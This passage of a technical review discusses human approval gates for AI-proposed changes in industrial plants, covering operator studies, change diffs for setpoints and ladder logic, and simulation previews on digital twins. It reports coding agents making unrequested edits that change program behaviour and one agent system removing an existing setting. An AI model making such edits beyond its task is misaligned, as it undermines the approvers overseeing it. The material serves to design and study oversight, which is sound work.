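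The 11 students in the first experiment had opened every reading they needed and still missed the problem, so putting more readings on the screen won't help people who make this mistake. A better display would show the value the diagnosis implies next to the measured value and mark the difference. If a proposal to fill the water works' tank is based on a level of 2.5 metres and the second sensor reads 3.9, the disagreement should stand out more than either number. Software that can calculate this mismatch could also hold the proposal back until someone explains the mismatch.

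The approver could also enter the reading before seeing the AI system's conclusion. That would make it harder to mistake the expected value for the one on the display. None of the AutoCAMS experiments tested this, and it would lengthen the review of every proposal, including the correct ones.

The student who saw the contradiction and still followed the aid needed a different kind of help. Following the aid in that situation isn't always irrational. If level sensors stick more often than the AI system makes mistakes, the AI system may well be right when the two disagree. The approver would need to know how often it has been right in past disagreements, since its overall success rate includes all the easy cases. Someone also needs the authority to hold the proposal while a technician reads the gauge at the tank. The experiment is weak evidence of how common this cause is, because only one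 of the 11 errors was a clear case and paid operators face different pressures from student volunteers.

### AI advice in simulated control rooms

A research group in Turin and Dublin has tested more recent AI methods in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied 47 graduate students in chemical engineering, about half of whom had an AI adviser. The adviser combined a model of cause and effect, built from expert knowledge, with a system that had learned control actions by trial and error. It displayed the likely cause of a problem and a short procedure, sometimes with an exact valve setting. Participants acknowledged the suggestion and then made the change themselves.

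Each participant worked through three upsets of 15 to 18 minutes, including a failed pressure controller on the methanol tank. On average, people with the adviser responded faster, recovered the plant sooner and reported less workload. They also looked more at the AI suggestion and less at the written procedure. The final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

Participants with the adviser also seemed less aware of the plant's state, although the article reports improved awareness in its abstract and lower awareness in its results and discussion. If awareness did fall, that matters for an approval gate, because an operator who knows less about the plant's state has less to judge a proposal against. The experiment did not test this directly. The researchers treated the adviser's suggestions as the best available actions, so following them closely counted as good performance,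 and participants had no chance to catch a wrong one.

The adviser helped less in the hardest scenario, where participants had to keep adjusting the cooling to control the reactor's temperature while other alarms sounded. Their accuracy fell and their workload rose. An approval gate would work poorly in such a situation, since the correct setting would keep changing while the operator was deciding.

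*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) draws on a wider study of 92 people, mostly students, only some of whom had the AI adviser. Several participants didn't immediately notice its suggestions, and participants frequently forgot to acknowledge them. At an approval gate, forgetting to acknowledge a good proposal would delay it while the process upset continued.

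Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI suggestions, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. This resembles false rejection, because the researchers regarded the AI's advice as sound and the doubt came from differences in presentation. An approver needs to be able to tell a real disagreement from a different description of the same action.

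These observations don't compare groups, so they don't show how often each problem would occur. They do suggest that operators can err by dismissing correct advice because it arrives in an unfamiliar form, as well as by trusting advice too much.

### Approving what a software agent plans to do

Studies of language-model agents test the systems most like present-day AI, although their tasks are very different from control-room work. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people recruited online to work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. It wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws.

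The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither. Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

In the two groups that could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans, and the same percentage trusted the correct ones. If those answers had been decisions at an approval gate, the gate would have rejected 13% of the wrong proposals and 13% of the right ones, giving a sensitivity (d′) of zero.

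That comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. The flawed plans belonged to different tasks from the correct ones, and a flawed plan could still work. The agent completed the credit card task correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs, despite the flaws in its plan. The currency task is a clearer case because its plan never produced the right result unless somebody edited it. The plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Even so, 80 to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. They had received instructions on the plan format, but the plan mentioned both transactions and would have looked complete to anyone who forgot that each step allowed only one action.

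Editing the plan let 10 to 13% of participants fix the currency task, but it also made correct plans worse. On a five-point scale, the quality of the correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In an alarm-clock task, correct outcomes fell from about 92% to 78% when people could edit the plan. A control room that lets approvers change 3.4 metres to 3.2 before accepting should therefore check the edited value as carefully as the original.

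Approving individual actions helped in one task. The agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the written request, and participants who saw each action before it happened could check it against the request instead of relying on the agent's own account. Among people who could not edit the plan, the success rate rose from 6%, but only to 23%. Involvement in both planning and execution also increased mental workload and did not make people's trust more accurate.

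Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined how the display affects such judgements in three studies, each with 12 people and an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, a participant read and believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order, but the browser showed only two. A plant has the same problem if the gate reports a value as written without reading it back from the controller.

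For the last study, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (a difference of 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants, but they are still a reason not to judge an approval screen by how quickly people use it or how sure they feel.

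Across these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Displays that emphasised the overall process made the problem worse, but participants felt lost when a display left it out.

Oversight can also work because people become more cautious. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising web agents on pages designed to manipulate users, for example through hidden terms. Supervision helped people avoid the traps in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. This looks more like a greater readiness to reject actions (a stricter criterion, in signal detection terms) than a better ability to tell harmful actions from safe ones (higher sensitivity).

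Eight participants in that study described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions while doing so. An approval gate avoids part of this difficulty because the proposal doesn't change while the approver reads it. However, the readings that supported the proposal may be out of date by the time anyone accepts it, because plant conditions keep changing.

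Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice errors that produce no visible failure. Thirty-six participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily recognised the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident in their judgement.

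Some participants who missed silent defects ran general checks that could not have exposed them, some never produced the evidence they needed, and some had the evidence but misread it. At the water works, a general check might confirm that the controller received the new settings and that the tank's level is steady. Both would still be true after someone approved lowering the low-level alarm from 1.5 metres to 0.5. To catch the problem, the approver would have to compare the old limit with the new one and ask how much time the operators would have left when the alarm sounded.

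## Change diffs for setpoints, parameters and control logic

A change diff shows what a proposal would alter, with the old and new values or logic side by side. Software can produce it by comparing the controller's current settings with the proposed ones, without forecasting the effects of the change. How much an approver can learn from the diff depends on which facts the designer puts beside the new value and, for control logic, on how the software compares the two versions.

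### Setpoints

A diff that reads "Raise the tank setpoint to 3.4" omits most of what an approver needs to spot a mistake. The diff should give the loop's tag and its plain name, since LIC-204 and LIC-205 are easier to confuse than "east tank" and "west tank". It should also show the current measurement, current setpoint and proposed setpoint side by side, each with its unit, because 3.4 could be metres or per cent.

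The size of a setpoint step matters because the controller's proportional term responds to it at once. In the simulated acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built, the level loop on the reflux drum changes the product flow by 12 kilomoles an hour for each kilomole of error. A 10-kilomole step in the setpoint therefore moves the flow by 120 kilomoles an hour, more than the normal flow of 73.2. A ramp rate of one kilomole a minute would spread the setpoint change over ten minutes. The loop ignores errors of up to 0.3 kilomoles, so a step of 0.2 might do nothing.

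The diff should also show the controller's mode. A setpoint accepted while the loop is in manual takes effect only when someone returns the loop to automatic, perhaps days later. In cascade mode, where another controller supplies the setpoint, the accepted value may last only until that controller's next update.

Distances to alarm and trip limits are hard to compare across loops, because one is in bar and another in kilomoles. Vyas and Mercangöz use a common scale when they test forecasts, and it would also work in a diff. For a lower limit,

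margin = (value − trip limit) / (normal value − trip limit)

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the trip. For an upper limit, it is the trip value minus the proposed value, divided by the trip value minus the normal value. For a lower limit, both subtractions are reversed. Raising the reactor pressure from its normal 3.0 bar to 3.4 bar, with the first trip at 4.0 bar, leaves a margin of 0.6.

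A diff that includes recent changes to the same loop reveals drift. Ten proposals might each lower the level setpoint of the water works' tank by 0.1 metres, and each diff would show a small step. A line giving last month's setpoint would show that it had dropped from 3.0 metres to 2.0.

### A diff for the leaking drum

The table below applies this list to the leaking reflux drum, where an AI agent lowered the level setpoint and brought the shutdown forward. The permitted range and trip limits come from the simulated plant. The other values are invented but are consistent with the plant's flows about seven minutes after the leak begins.

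| Line in the diff | Value |
|---|---|
| Tag and name | DR_LIC, reflux drum level |
| Present level | 24.0 kmol |
| Setpoint | 30.0 → 20.0 kmol |
| Step | −10.0 kmol |
| Permitted range | 16 to 40 kmol |
| Ramp rate | None, applied at once |
| Mode | Automatic |
| Low alarm | 15.0 kmol, 5.0 below the proposed setpoint |
| Trip limits | 10.59 and 45.37 kmol, 9.4 below and 25.4 above the proposed setpoint |
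| Changes in the past 24 hours | None |

Every line is accurate and the change looks harmless. The new setpoint is in range, clear of both trips and closer to the present level than the old one. The table would look the same if operators had deliberately cut production and a lower level was acceptable. It therefore gives the approver no basis for rejection until the level's recent history and the cause of the fall stand beside it:

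| Added line | Value |
|---|---|
| Level over the past seven minutes | Down from 30.0 to 24.0 kmol |
| Product flow | 1 kmol/h (normally 73) |
| Expected change in level, from flows in and out | +72 kmol/h |
| Measured change in level | −28 kmol/h |
| Unexplained loss | 100 kmol/h |

The loop has already cut the product flow almost to nothing and the level is still dropping, so the liquid must be leaving some other way. The falling level alone could suggest lowering the setpoint to match, but that would reopen the product line. The level would be 4 kilomoles above its target instead of 6 below, and the proportional term would raise the product flow from about 1 to about 121 kilomoles an hour.

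The diff could also give the distance to the trip in minutes. At the present rate of fall, the drum level would reach its low trip in about 29 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz's monitoring software makes the same extrapolation, but they treat it as a short-term indicator, not a validated prediction. The extrapolation assumes a constant rate, which this proposal would change.

Showing the flow balance on every diff would add five lines of clutter, and clutter contributed to pilots missing errors in the cockpit studies. The software could instead show the balance only when the expected and measured rates differ by more than the instruments' normal error. Some plants don't meter the condensed liquid, so the software would have to estimate that flow from the condenser's cooling.

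### Tuning values and alarm limits

An accurate diff of tuning values can still be hard to judge, because the numbers have no obvious physical meaning. The drum loop's proportional gain, Kp, is −12.0. Changing it to 12.0 alters one character but reverses the loop's action, so that it would drain the drum faster as the level fell. Both signs are normal at this plant, where six of the eight loops have negative gains and two have positive ones. The diff should therefore also state the direction in words, as in "a low level now increases product flow".

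Units cause a less visible problem. Some controllers take the integral multiplier Ki, while others take an integral time, Ti, where Ki = Kp/Ti. The drum loop has a Ti of 2 hours and a Ki with a magnitude of 6. If an AI system entered 6 in the Ti field, the integral term would act three times more slowly. The approver would see "2.00 → 6.00" and might mistake it for ordinary retuning.

A diff for an alarm limit is more useful if it shows how much time each value leaves operators to act. Suppose the water works' tank falls by 0.25 metres an hour at peak demand, and its outlet pump stops at 0.3 metres. Lowering the low-level alarm from 1.5 metres to 0.5 metres cuts the time between the alarm and the pump stopping from 4.8 hours to 48 minutes. A reviewer is less likely to approve this change by mistake if the diff shows "4.8 hours → 48 minutes" than if it shows "1.5 → 0.5".

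### Ladder and function-block programs

Much control logic runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeat the same program many times a second. The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines five languages for programming them, three of which are graphical. Ladder diagrams account for more than 80% of use worldwide, according to *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs* (2024). They resemble electrical circuits, so technicians who know wiring but not general-purpose programming can read them. Each horizontal line, or rung, connects conditions to an output such as a pump. Function-block diagrams use lines to connect boxes such as timers and comparators.

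Suppose a rung at the water works runs the outlet pump when there is a request for water and the tank isn't nearly empty. An AI system, asked to help with cleaning the pipes, adds a parallel branch with a "flush" condition. In words, the logic changes as follows:

old: pump = request AND NOT low level

new: pump = request AND (NOT low level OR flush)

A text comparison works line by line, which suits code that people write as text but not graphical programs. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026) explains that the common exchange format stores a graphical rung as a list of symbols with ID numbers, and each symbol records the IDs of those it connects to. If the editor renumbers the symbols after adding the branch, a text comparison marks dozens of lines, one of which is the new connection. The format also has a second, text-like encoding for the same logic. If the old program uses one encoding and the new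 program uses the other, nearly every line will differ even when the pump behaves identically.

A graphical comparison tool shows both versions as ladder diagrams and highlights the symbols that differ. An electrician could see at once that the flush contact forms a path around the low-level contact. But a tool that compares drawings may also highlight symbols that have only moved, and the reader still has to work out what the other changes do.

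Semantic comparison software looks for differences in behaviour by translating both versions into logical formulas and searching for inputs that give different outputs. The pump rung has three conditions, which give eight combinations. The versions differ only in the combination where there is a request, the tank is nearly empty and flush is on. The diff could then include a plain-language note that the pump can now run with the tank nearly empty.

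At least part of the ladder language can be translated into a form that an automatic solver can check, as ESBMC-GraphPLC and its companion *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) do. They test a single program against required properties and don't compare versions, but a comparison could use the same translation. The comparison would have to cover many program cycles, because timers and latches carry values from one cycle to the next. User-written blocks are harder, and ESBMC-PLC's remaining departures from the standard all concern programs that contain one.

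The order of rungs and programs can also matter. If two rungs write to the same output, the later one normally determines its value, so swapping them changes the plant's behaviour without changing either rung. ESBMC-PLC notes that the 2025 edition of the standard also requires a task to run its programs in the order they are declared. A comparison tool that treats reordering as cosmetic could therefore hide a real change.

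### Tracing logic to equipment

An approver may know the pumps well but not recognise a variable called M17. The diff should trace each changed variable through every rung that uses it, then to the outputs and the equipment they control. If M17 also closes the east tank's inlet valve, the diff should include that valve, even though the AI system edited only the pump's rung.

Tracing beyond the wiring requires a map of the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz's agents use one. Their map has 680 items and 1,157 relations, and links controllers, alarms, pumps and interlocks to the equipment they act on. For each decision, their software starts from the suspected fault and active alarms, collects everything one link away and then adds the actions connected to those items. They built the map for the AI agents, but a diff could use a similar one to list affected equipment for the approver.

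Deciding how far to search is difficult. In the scenario with the failing hydrogen vent, the agent's changes at the reactor caused trouble in the reflux drum, which a search one link from the reactor would probably miss. A search that went far enough might list most of the plant, and an approver would soon learn to ignore the list. The list also shows only what is connected, not how strongly a change in one vessel affects another.

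### The running version and the stored file

Engineers keep a project file for each controller on a server or laptop, but the program in the controller can differ from it. A technician may fix a fault by editing the running program and never update the file. Operators also change setpoints and tuning values directly.

In this invented example, an AI system works from the water works' stored file and proposes only a longer delay before a valve closes:

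| Setting | Stored file | Running in the controller | Proposed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve delay | 5 s | 5 s | 8 s |
| Level at which the pump stops | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |

Technicians had raised the pump's stopping level from 0.3 to 0.6 metres on the running controller after the pump drew in air, but the stored file still has the old value. Comparing the proposal with the stored file shows only the change the AI system intended. If the software loads the whole program, it also returns the stopping level to 0.3 metres, which is visible only when the proposal is compared with the running controller. A three-way display is better still, because it separates the AI system's changes from those already made on site.

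The running program can be difficult to read because some controllers hold only a compiled version, without the drawings and comments. In that case the software can at least test whether the running program matches the one compiled from the stored file, and block the proposal until an engineer explains any difference. The comparison should also include temporary overrides. If a technician has fixed a sensor's input at 2.5 metres during maintenance, the program may match the file while the controller works from a false level. The running version can also change during the review, so the software has to repeat the comparison just before it writes anything.

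### The size and order of a change

Most evidence on how people read diffs comes from software development, where a programmer submits a set of edits, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is added to the shared code.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that about 44% would withhold approval from an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. In practice, though, half of AI agents' pull requests receive no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). This doesn't prove neglect, since a reviewer can read carefully without commenting.

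In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners human-written code with parts labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% in more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they didn't examine those parts more thoroughly. The experiment didn't measure whether they found more faults.

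The complexity of a change seems to matter more than whether it is labelled as human or AI work. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers each decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Greater complexity made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions, but the label had no statistically supported effect. This is the closest of these studies to an approval gate because the participants accepted or rejected one specific change.

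Reviewers also seem to pay less attention to each file in a longer change. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. The odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file, which means ten additional files would lower the odds to about 40% of what they were. But files in the smallest pull requests, those with two or three files, needed later bug fixes more than 60% of the time, against 35% in those with ten files. Later bug fixes are a loose measure of missed defects, since well over half of the files in most size groups needed them. The associations are also weak and don't establish a cause.

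*First Come First Served* (2022) provides better evidence on order, from an experiment in which developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect when its file was shown last rather than first. If they had a 50% chance of finding it in the first file, they would have about a 26% chance in the last. The effect was clear for a mistake in handling an unusual input, but it didn't apply equally to both defects tested. Common review tools list files alphabetically. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina, 2023) found that, on a large commercial project, sorting by the amount of changed code placed the files that needed most review effort better than alphabetical order did.

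These effects probably apply to a proposal that edits twenty rungs, though they have little bearing on a single setpoint. The diff should begin with the rungs that can start, stop or protect equipment. Alphabetical order would be a poor choice, and so would sorting by size, because a one-symbol change to a pump's low-level stop can matter more than fifty new lines of reporting code.

Splitting a large proposal by purpose may also help. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) cites controlled evidence that reviewers of split changes report fewer false problems and search less for context. This suggests fewer false rejections, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch more errors. Splitting is also riskier in a plant than in software, where a bad combination of changes is easier to undo. If a new pump sequence is safe only with a new valve delay, an approver who accepts only the sequence makes the plant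 unsafe. The gate should present such edits together and apply all of them or none.

### Edits nobody asked for

AI coding agents often change more than the task requires. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They undid each block of changes separately and reran the task's tests to see whether it was needed. On one of their two sets of tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra edits were to tests and documentation. On average, 11% of the blocks of working code were unneeded by this measure, a slightly smaller share than in the developers' own patches. Of the unneeded blocks they examined further, 89% changed the program's behaviour.

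The 11% is an upper limit, because a block can serve a purpose the tests don't cover. The finding about behaviour matters more for a plant, because it means an approver can't assume that an extra edit is merely untidy.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case where extra edits did harm. A single agent added an option to a table-writing tool in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. A system with AI reviewers produced 32 lines for the same task and failed. Its change also removed an existing setting and added a function nobody had requested. One reviewer had raised the possibility of a user calling that function separately.

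Asking the AI system to check its own diff catches only some of the unneeded changes. In the trials by Goel and colleagues, self-checking found 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code it flagged was needed. A human approver can compare the diff with the original request if the gate shows both. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 32 practitioners used the AI prompt while reviewing without being told to, and some of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against. At the water works, an approver who saw the request "lengthen the valve delay" beside a diff that also changes the pump's stopping level would easily notice the extra edit.

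### Which errors a diff exposes

A diff is most useful when the approver already knows roughly what the change should be. Someone expecting a new level for the east tank can spot the west tank's tag, a value in the wrong unit or an implausible setpoint such as 34 metres. They can also spot an unrequested edit, if the diff is short enough to read and shows everything the software would write.

Other errors leave the diff looking normal. If a level sensor sticks at 2.5 metres, the diff shows that false reading as the present value. An approver can spot a change in the wrong direction only if they know which way the loop acts, so the diff should give the direction in words. A list of affected equipment may prompt the approver to think about a neighbouring unit, but it doesn't show whether the change will harm that unit.

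Even a perfect semantic comparison cannot show whether a change will cause harm. It can show that the outlet pump may now run with the tank nearly empty, but not how soon the pump would draw in air or whether the tank would refill first. Both depend on demand, the inlet flow and the tank level when flushing begins, none of which is part of the change.

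## Predicted trends and simulation previews

A simulation preview shows an approver what a proposed change would probably do to the plant before it reaches the controller. The software copies the plant's current state into a process model, a set of equations for how the plant responds, and runs the model forward with the change applied. A change diff can show that a pump would be allowed to run with its tank nearly empty, while a preview can estimate whether the tank would refill in time. That estimate depends on the accuracy of both the model and the starting state.

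### How the software computes a preview

Suppose that at 17:00 the AI system at the water works proposes lowering the tank's setpoint from 3.0 to 2.0 metres, to avoid pumping while electricity is expensive. The change diff looks acceptable, because 2.0 is half a metre above the low-level alarm. The preview starts from a balance of the water in the tank:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time step / tank area

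The tank covers 400 square metres. The town draws 300 cubic metres an hour until 21:00, and the inlet can deliver at most 200. For simplicity, this example assumes that the loop shuts the inlet valve when the level is above the setpoint and opens it fully otherwise. The software simulates the evening twice, once with the new setpoint and once with the old one as the no-action baseline. At each step, it calculates the valve position and then the new level.

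| Time | Level without the change | Level with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 3.00 m | 3.00 m |
| 18:20 | 2.67 m | 2.00 m |
| 20:20 | 2.17 m | 1.50 m (low alarm) |
| 21:00 | 2.00 m | 1.33 m |

With the new setpoint, the inlet stays shut until 18:20. After that, even a fully open inlet cannot keep up with demand, so the level falls well below the setpoint that looked safe in the diff. The approver could try a setpoint of 2.5 metres instead, which would give a lowest level of 1.67 metres, above the alarm.

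The starting level of 3.00 metres came from a sensor, but larger models also need values that no sensor measures. The usual solution is to run the model alongside the plant and correct it with each reading:

corrected estimate = model's value + gain × (measured value − model's value)

If the model gives 3.00 metres, the sensor reads 2.90 and the gain is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 2.97. A low gain filters out sensor noise but makes the estimate slow to follow a real change.

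Vyas and Mercangöz compute previews on a larger scale, using a model of an acetone plant with 113 variables. Their plant is a simulation, so they copy its exact state instead of estimating it. Of the variables, 41 build up or run down over time, such as the liquid in a vessel, and the software solves for the other 72 at each step. A 30-minute preview takes 300 six-second steps. The model includes the plant's control loops. Any preview of a setpoint change must include them, because the setpoint affects the plant only through them.

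Their preview keeps any fault active at the time of the decision and leaves out later scheduled events, including the end of the fault. This keeps the software from using knowledge of the future an operator would not have. A real gate's preview should still include known events. If the water works plans to shut down a supply pump at 19:00, a preview without the shutdown would be wrong.

### Straight lines, statistical forecasts and physical simulations

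A predicted trend may come from a straight-line extrapolation, a statistical forecast or a physical simulation. The curves can look alike on a screen, so the gate should show which method produced each one.

At 17:00 the tank has been steady at 3.0 metres, so extrapolating from the current rate of change produces a flat line whatever the AI system proposes, and the line gives the approver no basis for rejection. Extrapolation is more useful for monitoring a change after it takes effect, but it can still be wrong. At 18:00 the level would be falling by 0.75 metres an hour, and the line would reach the alarm level at 19:00, which is 80 minutes too early because the extrapolation does not account for the inlet reopening at 2.0 metres.

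A statistical forecast uses patterns in past records. If the tank usually drops to about 2.0 metres by 21:00, the forecast will predict the baseline well. But the records may not include an evening with a setpoint of 2.0, or operators may have used that setpoint only on wet days, when people watered their gardens less. In the second case, the records would associate low setpoints with small falls in level, and the forecast would attribute the effect of the rain to the setpoint.

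A physical simulation calculates the level from the flows, so it can handle a setpoint that nobody has tried. But engineers have to build and maintain the model, and running it takes time. In one set of OperAItor tests, decisions that used a simulation took 118 seconds on average, compared with about 8 seconds for decisions without validation. Simulation accounted for 117 of the 147 minutes that the software spent on decisions.

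A two-minute delay is acceptable for a tank that changes over hours, but it can be too long during a fault. When the pump that returns liquid to the acetone plant's column fails, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm this kind of failure. If the preview and the rest of the AI system's work take another two minutes, about three minutes remain for a person to approve starting the standby pump and for the pump to have an effect. A procedure agreed in advance would suit this case better than a new preview.

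### The no-action baseline and the margin rule

The baseline lets an approver separate the proposal's effect from what would have happened anyway. In the tank example, the level falls by 1.67 metres with the change, but 1.00 metre of that fall would occur without it. During a fault, the baseline can also show that a bad-looking proposal is acceptable. If the predicted trip comes after 29 minutes with the change and after 23 without it, the proposal is predicted to delay the trip by six minutes.

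Vyas and Mercangöz automate the comparison using the margin described earlier for change diffs, which is 1 at a variable's normal value and 0 at its trip limit. For each run, the software finds the lowest margin any monitored variable reaches in 30 minutes. A proposal fails if its run crosses a protective limit, or if its lowest margin is more than 0.2 below the baseline's.

As an illustration, suppose a vessel is normally 50% full and the safety system stops the plant at 10%. The preview gives a lowest level of 22% without the change and 12% with it:

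baseline margin = (22 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.30

proposal margin = (12 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.05

The proposal fails because its margin is 0.25 lower, even though the plant would not trip. If the lowest level with the change were 15%, the margin would be 0.125 and the proposal would pass.

The rule uses only the lowest margin in each run, so it can miss harm elsewhere. If a drum's lowest margin is 0.30 in both runs, a proposal that lowers the reactor's lowest margin from 0.90 to 0.35 will pass. The rule can also allow a gradual decline, since each new baseline starts from the state left by earlier changes. Five successive proposals that each reduce the margin by 0.19 would all pass, together reducing it from 1 to 0.05.

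The rule would reject the change that delays a trip from 23 minutes to 29, because the run still crosses a limit. Vyas and Mercangöz's separate digital-twin validator can accept such a change because it ranks a run without a trip above one with a trip, and a later trip above an earlier one. An approver might want the extra six minutes, for example to send someone to a jammed valve, so the gate should show both curves along with the result of the check.

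### Agents that test their own proposals

In several recent systems, a language-model agent tries a proposal on a digital twin before sending it to the plant. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version for a simulated plant with four mixing tanks. One agent proposes valve and pump settings, the twin simulates them, and a script checks the result. If the settings fail, another agent uses the reported problems to propose new ones.

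The test fault was a clogged pipe, which called for more pump power. GPT-4o, now an old model, took all 15 expected actions correctly with one retry when given a plain-text description of the plant. When given the simulation's source code instead, it took 12 correctly, missed three pump adjustments and needed six retries.

Gill and colleagues describe a safety system that takes over when the retries run out, but their pseudocode passes the latest failed action to the plant. A gate with this fallback would let through proposals that its own preview had just rejected. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) instead hand control to a conservative fallback policy or a human operator.

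That paper also lists coarse approximation of differential equations as a failure mode of language models. An AI system may write in its explanation that the tank "should settle at 2.0 metres" without running a simulation. The gate should keep such statements separate from the curves that a numerical model produces.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, extended the approach to a simulated reactor with three interacting control loops. In one scenario, deposits build up on the cooling surface, and the reactor keeps getting hotter even with the cooling valve fully open. The agent lowers the feed setpoint, which reduces both the heat released and the production rate. Before the change takes effect, the twin tests whether it is enough.

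Across three faults, GPT-4.1-mini produced a change that passed the checks in 28 of 30 runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 23. GPT-4o-mini did worst when the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, succeeding in only 4 of 10 runs, largely because it used up its five retries. Testing on the twin stopped the unsuitable changes but did not lead the agent to a suitable one.

None of these experiments put a human approver between the twin and the plant. If a gate used the same design, the approver would mostly see proposals that had already passed a simulation, often after several earlier attempts had failed. In one set of OperAItor runs, the agent's first proposal was accepted in only 3% of decisions that used the twin.

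Choosing the proposal that looks best on the twin also favours proposals that the twin happens to overestimate. Suppose four changes are equally good in reality, and the twin's estimate of each one's lowest margin has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the four estimates will be too high by about 0.10 on average, which is half the tolerance in the margin rule. With ten changes, the average overestimate rises to about 0.15.

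If the gate runs its preview on the same digital twin that produced the proposal, the preview repeats the twin's errors. Its agreement with the proposal is therefore weak evidence of how the plant will respond. A second model, built in a different way, could expose some of these errors. For example, engineers could check a physical simulation against a statistical model fitted to plant records. They would have to maintain both models, and somebody would have to investigate when the two disagreed, which would delay some correct proposals. The models could also share a mistake if both relied on the same outdated drawing.

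An easier measure is to show the approver how many versions the AI system tried and why the earlier ones failed. This warns the approver that the proposal was selected from many attempts, though it doesn't correct the forecast.

### Errors in the model and the starting state

The twin in OperAItor is an exact copy of the simulated plant and starts from its true state, so the results describe a best case. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test what happens when the model or the starting state is wrong. A real process model always differs somewhat from its plant, and the difference may not show during normal operation.

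Suppose scale has narrowed the water works' inlet pipe, cutting its maximum flow from 200 to 150 cubic metres an hour. On a quiet afternoon the valve is half open, and the model matches the plant. If the approver accepts the 2.0-metre setpoint, the valve opens fully that evening and the level falls to 1.0 metre, not the 1.33 metres shown in the preview. Replaying the past few hours in the model is an easy way to check for mismatch, but it would not reveal this one.

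A model can also omit an effect. The acetone simulator doesn't include flooding, in which rising vapour stops liquid from draining down the column, so its previews can't show whether a proposal would cause it. Vyas and colleagues point out that a twin can test an action only under fault conditions that someone has already modelled. The preview should list the faults it includes, because an approver could otherwise mistake a normal-looking curve for evidence that an unmodelled fault would cause no trouble.

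For mismatch, Vyas and colleagues suggest robust envelopes, online calibration and interval bounds:

- **Robust envelopes** keep predictions further from the real limits. The water works might require every preview to stay above 1.8 metres instead of 1.5. This would also reject the alternative setpoint of 2.5 metres, with its lowest level of 1.67, even if the model were accurate.
- **Online calibration** adjusts the model as new measurements arrive. It can correct the inlet's capacity only after the valve has opened fully, and it may hide a leak by treating the lost water as ordinary demand.
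- **Interval bounds** replace a single prediction with a range. If engineers know only that the inlet can deliver between 150 and 200 cubic metres an hour, the preview should give a lowest level between 1.0 and 1.33 metres. Someone has to justify the range, and a wide one may leave the approver unable to decide.

A preview that starts from the wrong state can mislead even if its equations are perfect. Suppose an undetected leak takes 60 cubic metres an hour from the tank. The preview gives lowest levels of 2.00 metres without the change and 1.33 with it, but the true values would be 1.40 and 0.84. The predicted difference between the curves is still fairly accurate, at 0.67 metres against a true 0.56, because the error affects both curves. The predicted distances from the alarm are badly wrong, however, since the level would fall below 1.5 metres even without the change.

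The comparison can also fail. With the leaking reflux drum, a preview that left out the leak would have shown the level settling at the new setpoint.

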